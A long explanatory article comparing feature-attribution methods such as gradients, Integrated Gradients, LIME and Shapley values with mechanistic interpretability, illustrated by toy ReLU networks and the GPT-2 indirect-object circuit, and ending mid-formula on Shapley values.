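# Classes of explainability methods for neural networks and how they differ from mechanistic interpretability

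## What does it mean to explain a neural network's prediction?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network tells a zebra from a horse, and reading the weights does not reveal those rules. Explainability research, which many researchers call interpretability, tries to show people why a network produces its outputs.

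Researchers have explained neural networks' predictions in four main ways. Some score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Some search for inputs that matter only in combination. Others look inside the network for concepts that people already use, or build networks that use the explanation itself to compute the prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is a newer line of work that tries to reverse-engineer the network's internal computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of that computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. These approaches answer different questions, so an accurate answer to one may not answer the others.

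### From input to output

A network consists of units arranged in layers. A photograph enters as a list of its pixels' brightness values. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with weights W and biases b then turns its input x into ReLU(Wx + b). The nonlinearity lets a unit stay at zero until its inputs cross a threshold, so later layers can respond to conditions such as "both of these at once". Without it, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums. Units between the input and the output are called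 hidden units.

The last layer of an image classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If zebra and horse were the only categories and had logits of 5 and 3, the probability of zebra would be about 0.88. Many explanations target the logit because the probability of zebra also changes whenever the logit for horse does.

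The gradient of an output measures how fast that output would change if each input number changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the gradient the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. Unlike a linear model's coefficients, which are the same for every input, a deep network's gradient describes only the neighbourhood of one input and may be quite different a short distance away.

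### One photograph of a zebra

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". Feature attribution would give every pixel a score, usually drawn as a heat map, with high scores perhaps along the animal's flank. A search for interactions would return a group of image regions and the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Stripes and a horse-like outline, for example, might together raise the zebra logit by far more than that sum. A concept-based method might find that an intermediate layer's activations encode the concept "striped" and that the zebra logit rises as they move in the direction of that concept. A self-explaining network would return its prediction along with the quantities used to compute it, such as a score of 0.97 for "striped" and 0.90 for "hooves".

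A circuit, as the term is used here, is a set of internal components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit description of the zebra prediction would identify units that respond to edges, units that combine edges into stripes, units that assemble legs and a muzzle, and the weights through which these feed the zebra logit. The zebra example is hypothetical, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported similar structures in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. One of its units responds to cars, and the weights leading into that unit favour wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top.

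### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has two meanings in these literatures. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word. Olah and colleagues use it for a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units (sometimes a single unit) that responds to a property such as a curve or a floppy ear. Bereska and Gavves note that traditional machine learning defined features as attributes of the input data, and that this definition fits poorly once a network forms internal patterns for things the input does not directly contain. The terms "input feature" and "learned feature" distinguish the two meanings.

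The stripes in the photograph are a set of pixels, and the network may or may not also have a learned feature for stripes. A heat map that highlights the zebra's flank doesn't show whether it does, since those pixels could raise the zebra logit through their contrast or colour alone. A concept is distinct from both the pixels and the learned feature. It is a reusable unit of meaning, such as "striped" or "legal text", which a network may represent through a learned feature. People usually pick concepts they can name, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for concepts inside networks that have no natural description in human terms.

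### After training or by design, one case or many

Post-hoc methods explain a network that was trained without regard to explaining it. Attribution, the search for interactions, most concept-based methods and most circuit analysis are post-hoc. Self-explaining architectures instead build the explanation into the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that this makes the explanation accurate, and argue that claims of inherent interpretability should be verified with the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language models weight the other words in a text while processing one of them. Some researchers regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

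Explanations also differ in scope. A heat map applies to one photograph, and the network may label another photograph of a zebra for different reasons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) associate attribution with the question of why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic work with the question of how it solves a general class of problems. Mechanistic researchers hope that a network that generalises well reuses the same computation across many inputs, so that one description covers them all. The distinction is less clear in practice. Barez and colleagues describe some circuit studies that account for a capability across a whole dataset, and others that trace how a model answered a single query.

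### Convincing and correct

An explanation can persuade people and still misdescribe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

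An explanation can help people without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Human ratings are also a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could recognise the model's true reasoning on sight would not need the explanation. If the zebra classifier relied on the dry grass behind the animal, for example, an incorrect heat map that outlined the zebra would look better than a faithful one that highlighted the grass.

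Plausibility still matters. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) requires an explanation both to make sense to a human user and to reflect the model accurately, and it proposes measures of how faithful an explanation is. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right, because any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so there is nearly always an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for evidence that a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

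This leaves open what a network's "reasoning" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on several assumptions. One, which they call the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Two very small networks are enough to cast doubt on this assumption.

### Two networks, one function

Both networks take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. Here, x1 could represent the presence of stripes and x2 the presence of a horse-like outline.

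Network A outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Network B outputs 1 − ReLU(2 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

Network A has a single hidden unit, which stays at zero until the sum of the inputs passes 1. Network B has two. Its shortfall unit, ReLU(2 − x1 − x2), measures how far the sum falls short of 2, and B subtracts that amount from a starting value of 1. Its correction unit, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), activates when the sum drops below 1 and adds back whatever B subtracted beyond 1. The values at the four corners are as follows.

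| x1 | x2 | A's hidden unit | B's shortfall unit | B's correction unit | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks compute logical AND on these corners and agree everywhere in between. The sum s = x1 + x2 runs from 0 to 2. When s is at most 1, A outputs 0, and B outputs 1 − (2 − s) + (1 − s), which is also 0. When s is between 1 and 2, A outputs s − 1. B's correction unit is at zero in this range, so B outputs 1 − (2 − s), which is also s − 1. Both networks therefore output 1 only when s is 2, which requires both inputs to be 1.

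A and B give the same outputs for all inputs between 0 and 1, but they compute them differently. A's hidden unit becomes active when the inputs are present together, while B's shortfall unit becomes active when something is missing. Under the model assumption, a method that describes the two networks differently is unfaithful, so a method that accurately describes their different circuits would fail the test. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers in the field work with this assumption, but leave the debate over its validity to others.

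Sundararajan and colleagues want attribution methods to ignore this kind of difference. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and they require that such networks receive identical attributions. They argue that training might settle on either set of weights depending on its random starting point, which should not affect the credit each input receives. This requirement is sensible for someone asking which inputs drove an output. They also say that their work does not address interactions between input features or the logic the network employs.

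That logic starts to matter outside the familiar range, because A and B are equal only where x1 + x2 is at most 2. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, A outputs 2 and B outputs 1, and somebody who knew the two mechanisms could have predicted this difference without trying such an input. There is already a hint of it at the corner where both inputs are 1. A's output keeps rising past that point while B's goes flat, so B has no single gradient there. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about large models, noting that two systems may behave identically on a test while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

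Looking inside a network does not guarantee a unique explanation, however. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search for mechanistic explanations of one small network trained on XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such an explanation has to specify which algorithm the network runs and where each step takes place. Many combinations of algorithm and location passed the usual tests, and the field has no agreed criterion for choosing among them. A and B are small enough that their formulas can serve as the full description, but for larger networks, what counts as the mechanism may depend partly on how one chooses to describe it.

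### From hidden units to circuits

Researchers began to look inside networks almost as soon as they could train hidden layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that adjusts each weight to reduce the error at the output. The same year, Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of twelve people each to complete statements from a person and a relationship. The input represented each person with a separate unit, so it encoded no similarities between people, but the hidden units learned to represent explicitly properties that the statements only implied. Later that decade, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, complained that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They proposed measuring a unit's relevance by how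 much the error grows without it, and used a derivative to estimate this with less computation. On a toy problem with a general rule and one exception, the unit for the rule had an average estimated relevance of 1.49, and the unit for the exception 0.17. Removing components is now a standard experiment in circuit analysis, and attribution methods came to rely on derivatives.

In the 2010s, as large image classifiers began to work well, most explainability research tried to explain single predictions through their inputs. Gradient-based saliency maps came first, followed by the attribution methods LIME in 2016 and SHAP and integrated gradients in 2017. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), interpretability in machine learning mostly meant saliency by 2020, although language researchers were already studying individual neurons and training probes, small classifiers that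 predict a property from a network's activations. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were attracting growing scepticism. The Circuits programme began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues proposed studying networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight, as biologists study cells. They also proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, which gives researchers a way to test their explanations.

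## How do researchers reverse-engineer the circuits inside a network?

Researchers disagree about which work counts as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues require an analysis to examine a network's internals, such as its units, activations or weights, and to support causal claims by intervening on those internals and measuring what changes. A heat map of the zebra photograph doesn't qualify because it relates pixels to a logit without describing what happens in between. A probe that reads "striped" from a layer's activations does examine the internals, but later layers may not use that information. The probe's finding becomes mechanistic if a researcher moves the activations along the probe's direction and the zebra logit changes.

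*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability more broadly, as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into human-understandable algorithms, and it includes methods that only observe the network. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing kinds of explanation, because observation can suggest a mechanism but can't show that the output depends on it.

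Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, whether the object is an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. Researchers break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. For neural networks, most of the tests are variations on ablation and activation patching.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, a researcher runs the network on an input, overrides the activation of one component, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The effect of component S on input x is then

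effect = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S overridden),

where M is a single number taken from the output, such as the zebra logit.

The researcher also has to choose the replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but the component may never take that value in normal use, and later layers may rely on its usual activation. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across that set and keeps what stays constant. Resampling substitutes the component's activation on another input.

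Activation patching makes a more controlled comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs, which might go as follows for the zebra classifier.

1. Run the network on the original photograph (the clean run) and save every activation.
2. Run it on a copy with the stripes painted out (the corrupted run).
3. Repeat one of these runs, but insert a single component's activation from the other.

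Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the zebra prediction back. Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Since the photographs differ only in the stripes, a component that restores the prediction must carry information that depends on them. Researchers often report the result as a fraction:

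recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted)).

A value of 1 means the patch restored the whole difference between the two runs, and 0 means it restored none.

### Taking the two small networks apart

Networks A and B compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1, but zeroing their units has different effects.

| Input | Unit set to zero | Normal output | Output after zeroing |
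|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A's hidden unit | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | A's hidden unit | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Both of B's units | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | B's shortfall unit | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | B's correction unit | 0 | −1 |

A outputs 0 unless its hidden unit raises the output, while B starts from 1 and subtracts for any missing input. At (1, 1) no input is missing, so B's "yes" comes from the constant in its formula, and ablating its two silent units doesn't change the answer.

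Patching shows less of this contrast. Suppose (1, 1) is the clean input and (1, 0) the corrupted one. Copying the clean activation of A's hidden unit into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, a recovery of 100%. Copying B's shortfall unit has the same effect. The experiment finds the right unit in each network, but the scores don't show that A's unit switches on for "yes" while B's switches off. To see that, one has to look at the activations and the signs of the weights.

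The scores are harder to interpret when (0, 0) is the corrupted input. In B, restoring only the shortfall unit gives an output of 2, a recovery of 200%. Restoring only the correction unit gives −1, a recovery of −100%. Only restoring both gives the correct answer of 1. Barez and colleagues warn that recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 in real models, which complicates the analysis.

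The choice of replacement value can even reverse a result. Zeroing B's shortfall unit changed the output at (1, 0) but not at (1, 1). Replacing the unit's activation with 1, its average over the four corners, changes the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 0 but has no effect at (1, 0), where the activation was already 1. Both experiments are valid. Zeroing shows what B outputs when the unit registers no shortfall, and mean ablation shows what B outputs when it registers an average one.

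### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit from input to output in GPT-2 small, a language model that was tiny even by 2022 standards. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of hidden units that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their results to it. The stream at the last token determines the logits, which are the scores for each possible next token.

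The task was to finish a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of them. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by subtracting the logit for the repeated name from the logit for the correct name. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

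The researchers switched a head off by replacing its activation with its average over sentences of the same form that mention three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but preserves the grammar. They then worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's activation only along chosen connections. This separates a head's direct effect on a later component from effects that pass through other heads. They identified 26 heads of seven types.

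| Type of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and records its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to the token after the first, which also signals the repetition |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Passes the signal on and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
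| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers are switched off |

Together these heads identify the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues tested the main roles separately. If the three name movers copy names, forcing one to attend to any name should raise that name's logit. In a simulation, the name was among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to "John", as the hypothesis predicted. The duplicate token and induction heads mostly communicate a location, much as a pointer does in a computer program. Altering the signal about where the first "John"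 stood reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

When the researchers switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying. An ablation that changes little or nothing therefore doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. In network B, ablation had no effect for a different reason, which was that the units were already silent.

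Because of this redundancy, Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three measures. Faithfulness, in the narrow sense used for circuits, means that the circuit performs about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is switched off. Under this test, the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. Completeness means that the circuit and the model still match when the same heads are removed from both. They matched when random sets of heads or whole types of head were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made their logit differences differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Minimality means that every head is needed in at least some condition, and each of the 26 heads contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference.

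A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's rather than 0.46 away. But removing heads from both the smaller circuit and the model quickly made their behavior diverge, because the model still had its backup heads.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence that repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers conceded that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit, but the prediction was specific and could have proved wrong.

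Even so, the account describes attention heads but doesn't explain the MLPs, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are switched off. The researchers also didn't understand how the S-inhibition heads come to attend where they do. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, later work found that the circuit can fail systematically on some harmless variations of the input.

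Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated much of the search. The ACDC method works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and deletes each connection whose effect is below a threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used one of these faster methods on GPT-2 small and three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, enlarging each circuit until it recovered at least 85% of the behaviour. Requiring a higher percentage could have produced larger circuits, so where a circuit ends is partly the researcher's choice.

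### From attention heads to attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that may each contribute to many unrelated behaviours, and individual units often do too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built circuits out of learned features. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of these features, only a few of which are active at once. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations rather than imitating a computation.

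Each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x is the residual stream at a layer, the activations of the learned features there are

a = JumpReLU(W x),

where W is a matrix of trained weights and JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that stays at zero below an adjustable threshold. Another set of weights turns the activations from that layer and all earlier ones into an estimate of the MLP's output. Training reduces the error of this estimate and penalises the use of many learned features. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer test model had 10 million of them, and the largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

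Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original but less accurate. For the test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues construct a local replacement model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this model freezes the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values in the original model, and adds an "error node" at each token and layer to supply whatever the transcoder missed. Its output on that prompt matches the original exactly. Because the model is built to match, this is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.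 Network A, for example, would be a perfect replacement for network B on every input between 0 and 1, but anyone who studied A to learn about B would get the mechanism wrong.

With attention and scaling frozen, each active learned feature has a linear effect on the next, so researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active learned features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge's strength is the source's activation times the weight connecting it to the target, and the strengths of the edges entering a learned feature add up to its input before the threshold. Even for a short prompt, the full graph may have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. Researchers then group related nodes by hand.

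In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one path that computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the rough size of the sum, which combine to give 95. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of groups of learned features in the original model. Suppressing the group for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98. The last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, as one would expect if separate paths compute them. The researchers caution against reading too much into the specific numbers. The 8 in 98 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Across prompts, they found that the effects of interventions generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

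Attribution graphs show what information the model moved from one token to another but not why it moved it, which is a large gap. When the test model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their method treats as fixed. In the GPT-2 circuit, the S-inhibition heads change what the name movers attend to, so an attribution graph would leave out the step that explains why the model chose Mary over John.

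Anthropic has since released open-source tools for making these graphs, and other researchers have extended the method beyond text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, and replaced all 32 MLPs under study with transcoders. On 512 prompts, the altered model made images that were qualitatively the same as the original's, though not identical.

Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute, and most of the resulting circuits explain the choice of a single token. Barez and colleagues regard explaining longer behaviour as a major unsolved problem, because the relevant computation may be spread across a long piece of generated text. A graph can show how Haiku arrives at "95", but explaining a plan that unfolds over a thousand tokens would require some way of joining and summarising a thousand such graphs.

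### How far to trust a circuit's score

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. A high faithfulness score can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automated search methods on benchmark tasks, with 30 random starting points for each task. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, faithfulness sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one, which gave researchers a reason to reject the better circuit after the search had found it.

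The result also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports several checks instead of a single score because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a case where zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same units in a language model. B's shortfall unit shows how this can happen without an error in either experiment, which suggests that researchers should always state the replacement value when they make a claim about a component's importance.

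Scores may depend just as much on which connections researchers keep. Some evaluations preserve every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with preserving only the selected connections. Many circuits that looked sufficient therefore relied partly on connections the search had rejected.

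### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may earn a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks small enough to check exhaustively. In the XOR network, which had two hidden layers of three units, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. On average, the units in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

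The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units where swapping activations between inputs had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. This stricter, causal test still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer spare units. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

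Network B shows one source of this ambiguity. Without its correction unit, B outputs −1 at (0, 0) and the right values at the other three corners. If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes" and anything else as "no", the shortfall unit implements AND with or without the correction unit. The correction unit therefore belongs to the circuit only if the exact output matters.

Redundancy can also leave several circuits that explain the same behaviour, and here more interventions can help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two units each copy the input and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the behaviour, so the two single-unit circuits are equally faithful and equally small. Switching off one unit in the full network changes nothing, but switching it off in a circuit that contains only that unit destroys the behaviour. Only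 the circuit with both units responds as the network does. The completeness test for GPT-2 small uses the same reasoning. It resolves cases where the rival circuits are all parts of one larger mechanism, but the 159 matches in the XOR network suggest that it won't resolve every case.

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more reassuring interpretation, based on language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits for continuing a sequence that the model has already seen, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but each also worked on the other words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers concluded that the search had sampled from many interchangeable descriptions of one computation, rather than finding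 separate mechanisms for common and rare words. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that they had trained to use two different rules. They analysed connections between whole components, so they could have missed specialisation at a finer level.

In real models, how common alternative circuits are may also depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds more widely, results from the toy networks would overestimate the problem for the answers a model is most confident in.

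Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares it to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or adjust a model's behaviour could use any circuit that works for that purpose. An auditor who must record how a model reaches its decisions is in a harder position. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that circuit-level evidence does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis, and it cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct. A partial remedy, recommended by Bayat Makou and colleagues, is to repeat the search several times and keep only the connections that appear in most runs.

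## How does feature attribution score the parts of an input?

Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributes to one output, such as the zebra logit for one photograph, and leaves out most of what circuit analysis looks for. Sundararajan and colleagues define this contribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so the baseline must be an image too, and a black one is a common choice.

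Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. Each depends on choices such as what replaces a missing input feature and which altered inputs to run through the network. Two methods can therefore produce different heat maps for the same photograph even if neither contains an error.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient,

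scoreᵢ = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ,

where F is the output to explain and xᵢ is one input feature. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all pixels at once, and no baseline is necessary. The resulting heat map, or saliency map, often shows the size of each gradient without its sign.

A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Multiplying it by xᵢ gives a rough contribution relative to a baseline of zero, which is exact for a linear model but can be far off for nonlinear models. Just inside the corner (1, 1), networks A and B both have a gradient of 1 for each input, so the two products add up to almost 2, although the output is almost 1.

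Gradients can also miss an input feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input, which removes much of the speckle from heat maps. With a little noise around (1, 1), SmoothGrad would give each of A's inputs a score of 1 and each of B's about ½, because about half of the noisy copies have x1 + x2 above 2, where B's output is flat. Those copies fall outside the range where the two networks agree, so the scores differ even though SmoothGrad does not examine the networks' hidden units.

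### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, equal to the whole change in the output.

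For network A at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, α). The output stays at 0 until α = ½, and after that the gradient with respect to each input is 1. Each input therefore scores 1 × ½ = ½. Network B gets the same scores because its output has the same gradient as A's along the whole line, although its two hidden units cancel each other out over the first half and only the shortfall unit is active over the second.

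The scores add up to 1, which is how much the output rose. The axiom of completeness requires this of every attribution:

Σ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Completeness makes sums of scores meaningful. For example, for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction's score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

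In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, and each point requires a gradient calculation. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 points. Users can check whether they have enough points by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For images they use a black image, and for text they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, with zeros. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0, including those in the zebra's black stripes. Sarpong and Commey prefer a blurred or average image. Another option is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, which increases the computation in proportion to the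 number of baselines.

No baseline is correct for every purpose. If the baseline is (1, 0), A's scores at (1, 1) become 0 and 1, because only x2 differs from the baseline. These scores correctly explain why the output is higher at (1, 1) than at (1, 0).

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the network's outputs. To explain the zebra photograph, it would divide the image into regions, hide random regions in many copies, and record the zebra logit for each copy. It would then fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. If zᵢ is 1 when region i is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the linear model is

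g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) [F(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

In this formula, x_z is a copy with some regions hidden, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which usually leaves only a few regions with nonzero coefficients. The coefficients φ₁ to φ_d are the scores. Each copy requires one forward pass. Whatever fills the hidden regions is the baseline.

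Suppose LIME explains A at (1, 1) by setting inputs to 0, with equal weight on all four corners and no penalty. The best fit is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂, which gives ¾ at (1, 1) instead of A's output of 1, so the linear model is inaccurate even for the input it is meant to explain. As the weight on the farthest corner, (0, 0), shrinks towards zero, both coefficients rise towards 1. A wide neighbourhood therefore gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients and a narrow one gives the gradient, but the network doesn't determine which width is right.

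### Shapley values and SHAP

An even simpler method, occlusion, removes one input feature at a time and measures how far the output falls. At (1, 1), setting either input of A to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a network, the idea is to add the input features one at a time in random order and record how much the output changes when each arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

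φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

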